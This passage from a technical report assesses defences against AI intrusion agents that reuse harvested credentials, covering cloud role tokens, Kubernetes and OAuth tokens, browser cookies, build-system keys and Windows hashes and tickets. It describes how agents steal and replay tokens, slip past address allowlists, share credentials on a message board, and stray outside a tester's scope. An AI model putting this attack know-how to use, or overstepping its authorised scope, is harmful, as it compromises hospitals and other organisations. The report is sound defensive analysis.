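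| Make the target refuse logins that bypass the broker | If the target owner agrees | Yes, on the test network | No |
| Cancel a harvested credential | Through the target owner | Yes, on the test network | No |
| Compare logins with approvals | If the target owner shares its records | Yes, on the test network | Only with records its agents can reach |

A contracted tester depends on the target owner for most of these controls, but it can ask for them. Before the test, the hospital could move its most sensitive servers behind the broker, remove administrators' hashes from the ward computers where the agent will start, and name someone who can cancel credentials at any hour. The hospital can't do any of this for the partner laboratory or a supplier, so the testing firm has to use its own controls to keep the agent off their systems.

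A laboratory can meet He and Yu's conditions almost completely, because no hospital staff need to log in to its test network. It can route every login through a broker and cancel all the planted credentials at once. It could also measure how often an agent tries to avoid the broker, which would be hard for a hospital. But the laboratory has no control over credentials outside the test network, just as OpenAI had none over Hugging Face's. The barrier around the network is therefore the laboratory's most important safeguard, and a broker can't replace it.

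A covert state operator can control its own servers, the tools it gives the agent and, as in the campaign Anthropic described, the decision to use a harvested credential. If the operator wants its agent to read a ministry's mail but stay out of a hospital on the same network, it has to enforce that limit itself, because the ministry's defences are meant to keep out all intruders and can't enforce a scope the ministry has never seen. A firewall between the ministry and the hospital may help by coincidence. The operator also can't ask the ministry to cancel a dangerous credential without revealing the operation. If the agent exceeds its scope, the operator may learn of it only from its own records or when the victim announces a breach.

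## Stopping harvested cloud and web tokens

An operator's vault and broker can't stop an agent with a shell from using tokens it finds, so the target's own services have to do it. They usually tie a bearer token to a key, machine or network address that a thief can't copy along with it, which makes it a bound credential. The token then fails on other machines but still works on its own machine, where an intrusion agent is usually already running.

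Suppose a nurse is logged in to the hospital's webmail on ward computer A when the agent takes the computer over. The agent copies the nurse's session cookie to the testing firm's server. If the mail service regularly requires proof from the ward computer's security chip, the copy soon stops working. But the agent can still open the mailbox from the ward computer, where the chip supplies the proof. Checking the cookie and the chip doesn't distinguish the agent's requests from the nurse's.

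Binding still helps, because an agent that can use a credential only on the machine it's bound to has to keep control of that machine and send its traffic through a network the hospital can watch. The agent also can't simply pass the credential to other agents, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

Stopping use in place takes other measures, and the hospital can give the credential fewer permissions, require a person to approve sensitive actions, or keep the credential off machines that an intruder is likely to reach. Approval doesn't work for a backup program that runs at three in the morning, because the program has to be able to use its credential without help. An agent that controls the program can therefore use the credential too.

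### Cloud role credentials

A metadata service gives a cloud machine temporary credentials for its role. An intruder can get them without controlling the machine if a program there fetches web addresses on request, such as a link previewer. The intruder gives the program the metadata service's address, and the program returns the credentials. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software for cloud systems, reports in *State of AWS Security* that attackers have used this technique, called server-side request forgery, for years.

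AWS's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a session token and attach it to any request for credentials. Getting the token requires a type of request that link-fetching programs rarely make, so an intruder who can choose only the address such a program fetches usually can't get one. The machine's owner can also limit how many network hops the response may travel, which can keep it from reaching pods on the machine.

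IMDSv2 doesn't stop an agent that can run its own commands on the machine, because the agent can make both required requests itself. A list of approved addresses had the same weakness at Hugging Face. According to Elastic, a security software company, the list blocked the agents when they first tried to make the dataset software fetch the metadata address, but they got the credentials once they could run code on the workers.

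Owners have to enforce IMDSv2 on each running EC2 instance, because an instance that also accepts the old type of request remains open to forgery, according to Datadog's *EC2 instance without IMDSv2 enforced*. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reports that half of EC2 instances enforced it in 2025, and that older ones were less likely to. The 2026 study doesn't repeat the count. Azure and Google Cloud have similar protections on by default, according to an earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*.

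Cloud providers' interfaces are reachable from the internet, so an agent that copies a role credential can normally use it from anywhere. A data perimeter is a set of rules that reject requests made with a valid credential unless they come from a trusted account or network. The owner can apply the rules to a single storage area, a private network connection, or the whole organization.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of its customers, found data perimeters in 55 percent of the AWS organizations it counted, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most applied them to individual storage areas. Organization-wide limits on what accounts can do were used by 2.3 percent, and organization-wide rules on resources by 0.4 percent.

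The 55 percent figure overstates protection against stolen credentials. Datadog counted an organization if any one of its policies contained any of 15 conditions, so one protected storage area was enough. Several of those conditions check which organization the caller's account belongs to, which blocks outside accounts but not a stolen credential for one of the organization's own roles. Only conditions on the network or address can block that credential based on where the request comes from. Even those don't help once the agent can connect from inside the approved network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face with a stolen VPN key.

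### Kubernetes service-account tokens

A pod-bound Kubernetes token can be copied and used elsewhere until its pod is gone, so the binding mainly protects against someone using copies left in old logs and backups.

Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's timeline shows why this did little against an agent inside the cluster. The agent read the service-account token in its own pod, queried the API server for the token's permissions, and later requested tokens for other identities, all requests that Kubernetes is designed to answer.

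A cluster's owner has better options than relying on the binding. Many pods, such as a worker that only converts files, never need to contact the API server. They can run without a token, so an agent that takes over such a pod finds none to read. The owner can also make the API server unreachable from the internet, so that a stolen token works only from inside the network.

For pods that do need a token, the service account's permissions matter most, especially whether the account can create pods or request tokens for other accounts. A cluster at Hugging Face applied this kind of limit when it refused to give secrets to a node's identity. The limit applies whether an attacker uses the token inside the pod or copies it elsewhere, because the API server checks permissions wherever the request comes from.

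Elastic lists detection rules for several of these steps, including one for newly requested service-account tokens. It demonstrated its alert-correlation tool by replaying the intrusion with made-up data based on public accounts, so the replay doesn't show how the rules would perform amid a real cluster's traffic. Another Elastic rule flags an AWS token used from more than one address. That can catch a copied token, but not one that the agent uses only from its original location.

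### OAuth tokens and proof of possession

An OAuth access token is normally a bearer token. Proof of possession links the token to a public key, and a program using the token has to show that it holds the matching private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has two standards for this.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie an access token to the client's certificate in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token. When the client contacts a service, the service checks that hash against the certificate on the connection and refuses the request if they don't match.

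The service has to request a certificate while the connection is being set up, before it receives any token, so its operator must decide in advance which addresses require a certificate. This works well for two hospital servers that exchange data all day, but less well for browser applications, because choosing a certificate in a browser is awkward for users.

In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) put the proof in the request instead, so it works over an ordinary encrypted connection. Suppose an application on ward computer A needs to read a patient's test results from the hospital's laboratory service.

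1. The application creates a private key and a public key.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a proof, which is a short message signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the type of request, the server's address, the time and a unique number.
3. The authorization server checks the signature. It then issues an access token linked to the public key, usually by including a hash of the key in the token.
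4. For every request to the laboratory service, the application sends the token with a new proof. This proof names the service's address and contains a hash of the token.
5. The laboratory service checks that the token is valid and that the proof's signature, address, type of request, time and token hash are correct. It also checks that the key in the proof is the one linked to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.
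6. Either server can also demand an unpredictable value, called a nonce, in the next proof. It refuses a proof without the nonce and supplies one for the application to use in another attempt.

An agent that copies only the token can't make the proof in step 4. If it also copies the private key, it can make any number of proofs, so DPoP's protection depends on where the application keeps the key. A hardware chip or a browser's store of non-exportable keys is a better place than a file or ordinary program memory.

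Even if the key is stored in a chip, an agent running code inside the application can have the chip sign proofs. Fett and colleagues point out that the agent can send requests from the victim's machine or pass fresh proofs to its own machine. The token works from either machine as long as the agent keeps its foothold.

The nonce prevents an agent from signing proofs for later use. Without it, an intruder who controls the application for ten minutes can sign proofs dated over the following hours and take them away with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. Proofs made in advance work only with the token they name and become useless when it expires, so Fett and colleagues advise short-lived tokens for services that don't use nonces.

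A harder problem is that an agent running code in a browser application may be able to start a new login in the background. If the victim's session is still open and the authorization server does not prompt the victim, the agent gets a token linked to the agent's own key. That token works on the agent's machine even after the victim's computer is switched off.

Both standards also depend on the receiving service doing the check. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support DPoP to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, because services normally ignore fields they don't recognize. This makes gradual adoption easier, but a hospital can issue bound tokens for years while some of its services still accept stolen copies.

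A useful partial measure is to bind only the refresh token, the longer-lived token an application uses to get new access tokens. The authorization server checks that binding itself, so the hospital doesn't have to update its other services. A stolen access token still works until it expires.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and designs against their eight requirements for controlling agents. In their assessment, mutual TLS and DPoP each meet only one requirement, binding a credential to its holder. Neither narrows the token's permissions or shortens its life. They also found that the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, give only partial protection against stolen tokens. The rules restrict each token to one server, so a thief can still use a stolen token at that server but not at others.

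### Microsoft's sign-in tokens

Microsoft has its own version of a bound refresh token. When a user registers a Windows computer with Entra, Microsoft's login service for organizations, Entra issues a sign-in token tied to that computer. Applications use this token to get access tokens. An administrator can switch on Token Protection, which makes Entra refuse sign-in tokens that aren't tied to a computer.

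According to Microsoft, Token Protection is generally available on Windows and in preview on Apple devices. It covers installed programs, such as desktop Outlook, that connect to Microsoft's mail, file-sharing and meeting services. It doesn't cover browser applications, except in a preview for those that manage Azure resources. Microsoft recommends starting with a small group of users because some programs and devices don't support the control.

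The binding applies to the sign-in token but not to the access tokens that applications get with it. For access tokens, Microsoft has continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies a service when to stop trusting a user's tokens. Microsoft lists five events that trigger this: the account is deleted or disabled, the password is changed, multifactor authentication (a second proof at login) is turned on, an administrator revokes the user's tokens, or Microsoft's detection software flags high risk. The notification can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service.

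Services can also check the address a request comes from, and this check takes effect immediately. If the hospital allows access only from its own addresses, its mail service refuses a token that the agent has copied to a server elsewhere. The check doesn't stop the agent from using the token on the ward computer, because that computer's address is allowed.

The address check has gaps. By default, if a user connects to Entra from an allowed address but to the mail service from a different one, Entra attributes the mismatch to unusual network routing and issues a one-hour token that suspends the service's check. An administrator can remove this exception with a stricter setting, which was still in preview according to Microsoft's *Strictly enforce location policies using continuous access evaluation (preview)*. The immediate check also doesn't work for country-based rules, and continuous access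 evaluation doesn't support guest accounts, which organizations often give to contractors.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) relays a finding that one of the five events, switching on multifactor authentication, triggers the control only in an older setup for individual users. Requiring multifactor authentication through a policy, as Microsoft recommends, doesn't trigger it. A hospital that adds such a policy after a theft shouldn't assume that the thief's tokens have stopped working.

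### Browser session cookies

Malware on a computer can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) concludes that software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials make cookies expire quickly and let only the original computer replace them.

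When a user logs in to a participating website, Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and gives the site the public key. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. Before issuing a new one, the site makes Chrome prove that it still has the private key, which can't leave the chip. The rest of the site keeps using ordinary cookies.

A thief who takes a cookie and leaves has access only until it expires. An agent that stays on the computer can copy each new cookie as Chrome receives it and use it elsewhere, because the cookie is still a bearer token between renewals. It can also use the browser directly. So this control stops use elsewhere only once the agent has lost access to the computer and the last cookie has expired.

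The website has to support the control by adding one service that registers keys and another that renews cookies, but Chrome's users don't have to switch anything on. The control arrived in Chrome on Windows in early 2026. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives the version as 145, while the April announcement that Rubery also helped write gives it as 146. Google planned to release a macOS version later. In May, the control became generally available and on by default for users of Google's office software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

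A hospital that uses Google's mail on Windows computers with Chrome therefore has this protection automatically, but its own appointment website doesn't until a developer adds it. Logins through a central identity provider are another gap, because Google is still developing a way to keep sessions on the websites users reach through that provider tied to the key from the original login.

Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in theft of protected sessions but give no figures. They all work on the product. Thieves may also have moved to unprotected sites.

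### Build-system tokens

A build system needs permission to change the systems it installs software on. In the six-system example, the deployment token on build server C gave access to the domain controller. Many build systems store such tokens as secrets that stay valid for months or years.

With keyless authentication, the build server stores no cloud key, so an agent that searches it between jobs finds none to steal. When a build job starts, the build platform gives it a signed statement identifying the job and its code repository. The cloud provider checks the signature against the platform's public key and, if it has a rule that trusts that repository, returns short-lived credentials.

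An agent that can run code inside a job gets the job's credentials. It may not need to break into the build server, because many projects run automated tests on code that anyone proposes. Datadog describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that spent ten days probing the build jobs of major open-source projects, including Datadog's own. It ran code in most of its targets and took over one repository completely. Owners can limit the damage by trusting only jobs that run on reviewed code and by giving test jobs no cloud access.

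Adoption varies by provider. Datadog counted how organizations that use GitHub Actions, a popular build service, log in to each cloud.

| Cloud | Keyless only | Both methods | Long-lived keys only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

An organization that uses both keyless authentication and long-lived keys still has keys for an agent to find. Counting such organizations, 46 percent of the AWS group, 78 percent of the Google Cloud group and 95 percent of the Azure group had long-lived keys. The AWS figure has improved steadily from 2024, when only 37 percent used keyless authentication alone.

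Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code, added continuous access evaluation in August 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Before that, someone with a stolen access token could keep using it for up to an hour after an administrator disabled the account.

### Static API keys

Some services let the owner of a static key restrict the addresses from which it can be used, but it is better to replace the key with temporary credentials. With workload identity, a program receives these credentials after proving its identity through the platform it runs on, as Kubernetes pods can do with a cloud provider. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives programs this kind of identity and renews it automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that it fully meets three of their eight requirements because it binds credentials, keeps them short-lived and replaces the underlying keys.

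Replacing a static key with workload identity may not shrink the reachable set. In the six-system example, a script on file server B contained a key to cloud account D. If the hospital removes the key and lets the script get temporary credentials through B's identity, an agent with administrator rights on B can request the same credentials, so D stays in the set. The change does protect against an intruder with only ordinary rights on B and anyone who finds an old copy of the script.

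Old keys are becoming more common on two of the three big clouds. Datadog found that the share of AWS user accounts with keys more than three years old rose from 20 to 30 percent between 2023 and 2026. The share rose from about 17 to 29 percent for Google Cloud service accounts, but fell to about 13 percent for Azure's equivalent after peaking in 2024.

AI services are adding new keys, which thieves want because they can resell access to the models. Nearly half of organizations that use Google's Gemini models through the cloud have long-lived keys for them, compared with 17 percent for Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent. Azure creates such keys by default, and 97 percent of organizations leave them in place.

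A cloud administrator can forbid the creation of new keys, but old keys keep working until someone finds and deletes them. The hospital also cannot use workload identity with an outside service that accepts only keys. Those keys are better kept in a vault, and the hospital can ask the supplier to limit what each one can do.

### What a short lifetime can do

An agent that can read a token from a file, a metadata service or a browser can usually read the replacement token from the same place. If the agent keeps its foothold for a time F and each token lasts for a time L, its access can last up to F + L, provided that the tokens can be copied and it takes a new one just before losing the machine. Shortening L reduces only the access that remains after the agent loses its foothold.

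If the agent keeps its foothold for three days, it can have up to 96 hours of access with 24-hour tokens and up to 73 hours with one-hour tokens. Cutting the lifetime to ten minutes shortens that access by less than another hour. If the foothold lasts only five minutes, access could last slightly over a day with 24-hour tokens but only 65 minutes with one-hour tokens. Short lifetimes therefore work best when the owner removes the intruder quickly.

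Short lifetimes also help when an agent finds credentials in places where nothing renews them. One-hour tokens in a day-old log, backup or leaked file have already expired. The 14 Hugging Face user tokens that an agent found in a public dataset still worked, as did the authentication keys in the 2022 mail-server export that Vapor Panda's agent used. A one-hour lifetime would almost certainly have made the user tokens useless, and regular replacement would have done the same for the mail server's keys.

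A token can also expire during a slow handover between agents. Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after an agent first obtained them, by which time a 15-minute token would have expired. An agent could avoid the delay by posting each new token automatically.

Datadog says that Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, collects stored keys and also short-lived credentials from metadata services. The short-lived credentials' expiry protects their owner if the attackers wait until the next day to use them, but not if the malware uses them immediately.

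Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". For applications that support continuous access evaluation, it lengthened the lifetime of access tokens from the usual one hour to as long as 28, reasoning that Entra can cancel them when a relevant event occurs. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, but that is doubtful when nobody has noticed the theft, because no event triggers the cancellation. Unless the hospital also restricts network addresses, a copied token can then work elsewhere for up to 28 hours. The change hardly affects an unnoticed agent on the ward computer, which could have taken a fresh token every hour anyway.

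### The controls compared

In the table, "elsewhere" means on a machine other than the one the credential belongs to, and "in place" means that the agent controls the program or machine that normally uses the credential.

| Credential | Control | Stops use elsewhere | Stops use in place | Who must switch it on | Availability in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud role credentials | Metadata-service hardening | No, but prevents some thefts | No | Owner of the cloud account, for each machine | Default on Azure and Google Cloud; compulsory on about half of AWS machines in 2025 |
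| Cloud role credentials | Network-source conditions | Yes, outside the approved network | No | Owner of the cloud account | Available on AWS; 55% of organizations have some data perimeter, though not always one based on network |
| Kubernetes service-account tokens | Binding to a pod | Only once the pod is gone | No | Nobody, for tokens that Kubernetes places in pods | Built into Kubernetes |
| OAuth tokens | Mutual TLS | Yes, if the agent can't copy the private key | No | Authorization server, application and each receiving service | Published standard; support varies by service |
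| OAuth tokens | DPoP | Yes, if the agent can't copy the key or have it sign | No | Authorization server, application and each receiving service | Published standard since 2023; support varies by service |
| Microsoft sign-in tokens | Token Protection | Yes | No | Organization's administrator | General on Windows; preview on Apple devices; mostly installed programs |
| Microsoft access tokens | Continuous access evaluation | Yes, with an address rule; otherwise only after a triggering event | Only after a triggering event | Mostly automatic; an administrator sets the address rule | Microsoft's main office services and Azure DevOps, with supported applications |
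| Browser session cookies | Device-bound sessions | Once the last copied cookie expires | No | Website's operator | Chrome on Windows, at participating sites; default for Google Workspace users |
| Build-system tokens | Keyless authentication | Once the temporary credentials expire | No | Owners of the build system and the cloud account | All major build platforms; used exclusively by 54% on AWS, 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure, among GitHub Actions users |
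| Static API keys | Workload identity instead of a key | Once the temporary credentials expire | No | Program's owner, if the service supports it | All three big clouds; many outside services still accept only keys |

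## Stopping harvested Windows domain credentials

An agent that copies a hash or ticket from a Windows computer's memory can often log in as the credential's owner from another machine. Some Windows controls prevent the copying, and others make the domain refuse a stolen credential used from the wrong machine.

### How a Windows domain logs a user in

Suppose a nurse logs in to ward computer A and opens a folder on file server B.

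1. The nurse types a password, and computer A calculates several keys from it. One is the NT hash, the password hash that older Windows logins use. Others are for AES, the modern encryption standard.
2. Computer A encrypts the current time with one of these keys and sends the result to a domain controller. The controller has the same keys in its database, so it can check the message.
3. The controller returns a ticket-granting ticket, which the computer can exchange for other tickets. The controller encrypts it with the domain's master key, which only domain controllers hold.
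4. When the nurse opens the folder, computer A sends this ticket to the controller and asks for a service ticket for B.
5. The controller encrypts the service ticket with B's own key and sends it to A.
6. Computer A presents the service ticket to B, which decrypts it, sees who the nurse is and decides whether to open the folder.

This is a Kerberos login. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos SSP/AP*, Windows uses another method if no Kerberos server is available. That method is the older NTLM, in which B sends A a random number, A combines it with the NT hash, and the domain controller checks the result.

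Neither protocol uses the password after step 1, so an agent with stolen credentials can authenticate without it. An agent with the NT hash can answer NTLM challenges. If the domain still accepts RC4, an old cipher, the agent can also complete step 2, because the RC4 key is the NT hash. An agent with a ticket-granting ticket and the temporary key stored with it in memory can start at step 4.

| Credential | Where Windows keeps it | What a thief can do with it | How long it works |
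| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | On disk, for services, scheduled tasks and saved logins | Log in as the account | Until somebody changes it |
| NT hash | Memory, each machine's own account database, and domain controllers | Log in through NTLM, or through Kerberos where the domain accepts RC4 | Until the password changes |
| Ticket-granting ticket | Memory | Get service tickets for anything the user can contact | 10 hours by default, and usually renewable for a week |
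| Service ticket | Memory | Log in to one service | Up to 10 hours by default |
| Domain master key | Domain controllers | Make ticket-granting tickets for any account | Until administrators replace it |

An administrator can change the default 10-hour limit to anything up to 99,999 hours (more than 11 years), or to zero, so that tickets never expire. An American defence baseline, reproduced in Tenable's *DISA STIG Microsoft Windows Server 2022 v1r1*, forbids zero and anything above 10 hours. Even with the default limit, Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* warns that service tickets issued before the hospital disables an account may still work afterwards.

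### Hashes and tickets in memory

Windows keeps credentials in a computer's memory when someone logs on in person. According to Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication*, it also keeps them there for remote-desktop sessions, running services, scheduled tasks and jobs that a remote administration tool runs. An administrator who repairs ward computer A over remote desktop therefore leaves a hash in its memory too.

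Smart cards don't solve this, because Windows still keeps an NT hash for an account that logs in with one. If the account is required to use a card, Windows gives it a random hash that, according to Microsoft, doesn't change. Newer domains can replace the hash automatically, but elsewhere a thief could use it for longer than the hash of a password that the user changes every few months.

Credential Guard is Microsoft's main protection for hashes and ticket-granting tickets in memory. It uses the processor's virtualization features to isolate a small area of memory from Windows. A process in that area holds the secrets, and the ordinary login process sends it requests when it needs them. Even an agent that controls Windows with administrator rights can't read the isolated memory.

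Microsoft lists what this leaves exposed:

- Service tickets. In the six-system example, the ticket on B that opens build server C is one of these, so Credential Guard on B wouldn't break that link.
- Passwords that a user types when a program asks for an NTLM login, and anything that malware records from the keyboard.
- Local accounts, including each machine's own administrator.
- Credentials that other companies' software manages for itself.
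- Use in place. Malware on the computer can still use the rights that go with any credential there.

Saved website passwords also remain exposed, because the programs that use them need the real password. According to Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard*, Windows still passes a user's password to login modules from other companies when the user logs in or changes it, so a malicious module could collect passwords without accessing the protected area.

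Credential Guard has also had flaws. NetSPI's *CVE-2025-21299 and CVE-2025-29809* describes a way to extract a ticket-granting ticket even when Credential Guard is on. Microsoft addressed this in its January and April 2025 updates, so a computer without those updates is still vulnerable.

Credential Guard has been on by default since Windows 11 version 22H2 and Windows Server 2025, but with many conditions. According to Microsoft's *Credential Guard*, the computer needs suitable hardware and an Enterprise or Education licence, so a ward computer with the Pro edition normally doesn't qualify. Servers must belong to a domain and not be domain controllers. If an administrator explicitly turned the control off before an upgrade, it stays off. By default, an administrator or an intruder with the same rights can also turn it off remotely. The hospital can prevent this by locking the setting in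 the computer's firmware.

Hospitals have reasons to turn off Credential Guard. It can stop automatic logins to wireless networks and VPNs that use older password methods, and it can prevent running virtual machines from being moved between servers. Administrators can't exempt one program, so if an old application needs a blocked feature, they have to replace the application or leave the whole computer without the protection.

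A related control, LSA protection, stops ordinary programs from reading the login process's memory and lets that process load only trusted, signed code. Microsoft turned it on by default in Windows 11 version 24H2, though upgraded computers first go through a five-day evaluation period. It runs inside Windows, so an intruder who controls the Windows kernel can get around it.

Under unconstrained delegation, some older services receive a copy of each user's ticket-granting ticket so that they can act for the user elsewhere. An agent that takes over such a server can collect the tickets of everyone who connects, possibly including a domain administrator. Microsoft recommends removing the feature and marking privileged accounts so that no service can act for them. Credential Guard also blocks unconstrained delegation for users on the computers where it runs.

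### Four-hour tickets and approved computers

The domain controller refuses NTLM logins from accounts in the directory's Protected Users group and doesn't let them use RC4 when they log in through Kerberos. The computers they log in to don't keep their NT hashes, or their other long-term keys once the first Kerberos ticket has arrived. An attacker who finds a member's NT hash elsewhere, such as in an old backup, can't use it to log in to the domain.

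Tickets remain in memory, but members' ticket-granting tickets last four hours and can't be renewed. An ordinary ticket usually lasts 10 hours, but a thief can keep renewing a stolen copy, by default for up to seven days. Service tickets can't outlast the ticket-granting ticket used to get them, so they are limited to four hours too. The fastest agent in dos Santos's tests took over three domains in half that time.

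Microsoft's documentation gives two different limits on ticket lifetime for members of Protected Users. *Protected Users security group* gives 240 minutes, while *Protect user accounts with the Protected Users group* mentions a maximum of 600. UT Austin's *Protected Users Group*, written for its staff, also gives four hours. The 600-minute figure is probably a mix-up with the ordinary 10-hour default. A hospital can confirm the limit by checking the expiry time on a member's ticket.

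The Protected Users group is empty by default, and adding accounts carelessly can lock people out. An account whose password dates from before the domain supported AES has no AES key, so it can't log in as a member until someone changes the password. Members also can't log in when their computer can't reach a domain controller. Microsoft warns against adding every domain administrator at once, and says never to add service accounts because the machine that runs the service always has the password.

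Authentication policies can restrict which computers an account may log in from. If an administrator's account is limited to three dedicated workstations, the domain controller refuses to issue a ticket-granting ticket when the request comes from ward computer A. The policies can also set ticket lifetimes, including for service accounts. They never apply to the domain's built-in Administrator account, even if someone assigns a policy to it, so the hospital should give that account a long random password and use the account only in emergencies.

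### The link from A to B

In the six-system example, the agent gets from ward computer A to file server B with the hash that an administrator left in A's memory. The hospital could use Credential Guard on A, or it could limit the administrator to dedicated workstations and add the administrator's account to Protected Users. Which option breaks the chain depends on where else the credential is.

| What the agent finds on A | With Credential Guard | With the sign-in policy |
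| --- | --- | --- |
| The administrator's hash in memory | The agent can't copy it | The administrator can't log in to A with the domain account, so no new hash appears |
| The administrator's password, stored for a scheduled task | The agent can use it | The domain controller refuses it from A |
| The administrator's password in a script | The agent can use it | The domain controller refuses it from A |
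| The administrator's open session | The agent can use it in place | There is no such session |

Credential Guard works only if the agent can't get the credential from anywhere except the hash in memory. The scheduled task realistically could give it another source. Windows stores the task's password encrypted on disk so that the task can run after a restart, and an agent with full control of A can decrypt it. The agent could then reach all six systems despite Credential Guard on A, whereas the sign-in policy would limit it to A.

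The policy also breaks the scheduled task, because the task uses the same account from the same computer. The hospital has to move the task to another account first, which takes work but shows administrators where their passwords have spread.

A simpler setting on A can forbid the administrator from logging in there. That keeps new hashes out of A's memory, but the agent can still use a password it finds in a script to log in from A to B. The authentication policy is stronger because the domain controller checks where the request comes from.

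The controller makes this check when it issues the ticket-granting ticket, so an agent that copies the ticket from an approved workstation may be able to use it elsewhere until it expires. An agent that takes over the workstation can act as the administrator directly. Microsoft therefore recommends that administrators work on dedicated computers where nobody reads email or browses the web.

The hospital still needs someone to repair ward computers, so it can create a support account that is an administrator only on those computers. An intruder who finds that account's hash on A can then use it to log in to every other ward computer, but not to B.

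### Local administrator passwords

Every Windows computer stores NT hashes for its local accounts, such as the built-in administrator, in a database on its own disk, separate from the domain's. Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview* explains that the NT hash contains no salt, the random data that many systems add so that equal passwords produce different hashes. If a technician sets the same administrator password on 400 ward computers, all 400 store the same hash, and an agent that reads it on one can log in to the others. Credential Guard doesn't protect this database.

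The Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS), built into current versions of Windows, gives each computer's local administrator account a different random password. The computer generates the password, stores a copy in the directory for authorized support staff to read, and replaces it on a schedule, by default every 30 days. An agent that controls one computer can still read the hash of that computer's local administrator password, but the hash works only on that computer.

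LAPS can also replace the shared support account. A technician who needs to repair A looks up A's password, and any trace of it left on A can't be used to log in to other computers. The hospital can have the computer change the password after each use.

The weak point is read access to the passwords in the directory. If the hospital has given a large group that access, an agent with any account in the group can look up the password of every computer. Dos Santos gives his harness instructions for this mistake, and they also cover the passwords of managed service accounts.

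### Service-account passwords

Limits on failed logins don't apply when an agent tests password guesses against a service ticket on its own computer, and they don't reliably stop guessing at the login prompt either. The harness that dos Santos tested looks up the domain's limit, then tries one password per round to stay below it.

Group managed service accounts protect against password guessing by using random 120-character passwords that the domain changes automatically. Only servers that the hospital names can retrieve these passwords. For services that can't use a managed account, Microsoft recommends passwords of at least 14 characters, preferably random.

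Random passwords matter more than the choice of cipher. Kerberos with RC4 allows fast guessing because it turns a password into a key in one quick step, while Kerberos with AES repeats the calculation thousands of times. But an agent that can test a million AES guesses a second will still get through a list of ten million leaked passwords in ten seconds. A password of fourteen random characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard has about 4 × 10²⁷ possibilities, and trying them all would take more than 100 million years at a trillion guesses a second, even with RC4.

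An agent with administrator rights on a server that uses a managed account can get the account's password the same way the service does. Windows Server 2025 introduced delegated managed service accounts, which can work with Credential Guard to protect the credentials even if an intruder takes over the server. The agent could still use the account from that server, and the hospital has to upgrade its domain controllers before it can use these accounts.

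Microsoft also removed RC4 from the Kerberos defaults during 2026, in three steps described in Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026):

1. The January update made domain controllers log services that still depended on RC4.
2. The April update made AES the default for service accounts without an encryption setting of their own, but administrators could return to the logging-only mode.
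3. The July update removed that option, as Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) confirms.

The change doesn't cover a service account or domain whose administrator has explicitly allowed RC4. Microsoft says it won't change a domain-wide setting that allows RC4, and the controller only logs a warning each time its ticket service starts. Hospitals are likely to have such exceptions because of old equipment. An image archive that runs on another operating system may have only an RC4 key, and after the April update it might reject the new tickets. Microsoft advises allowing RC4 for that one account if the supplier can't fix the device. Allowing RC4 for the whole domain is easier, but it again exposes every service account that lacks its own setting to faster password guessing.

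Services can also stop working if their accounts have no AES key. Changing the account's password normally creates one and is the proper fix. An administrator in a hurry may allow RC4 instead, and nothing will force a return to AES later.

### Restricting NTLM

Turning off RC4 doesn't turn off NTLM, and a stolen NT hash still works wherever a server accepts NTLM logins. The hospital can have its servers and domain controllers refuse NTLM, with exceptions for named machines. It would normally record NTLM logins for some weeks first, because old printers, scanners and medical devices may depend on them. Windows may also use NTLM when it can't use Kerberos, for example when a program contacts a server by its IP address.

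Refusing NTLM stops the agent from logging in with the hash directly, but the agent might still use the hash to get a Kerberos ticket if the domain accepts RC4 at login. Protected Users therefore forbids both NTLM and RC4. The hash also stays usable on any machine exempted from the NTLM ban, so a hospital that exempts its file servers gains little.

Restricting NTLM also helps prevent relay attacks, in which an intruder in the right place on the network passes along someone else's live NTLM login and impersonates that person without learning the hash. Credential Guard doesn't stop these attacks, because the victim's own computer produces the correct response to the server's challenge.

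In a normal remote-desktop session, the remote computer receives the administrator's password and keeps credentials in memory. Restricted Admin mode avoids this by proving the administrator's identity with the NT hash or a service ticket, but it also lets a thief with a stolen hash open a session without the password. The hospital should use this mode only together with limits on NTLM.

### Certificates

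A domain can also accept a certificate at login. The computer signs the request in step 2 with a private key instead of encrypting the time with a key made from a password. Microsoft recommends replacing passwords with smart cards, security keys or Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN to unlock a key on the computer. With these methods, the agent has no password to guess or find in a script.

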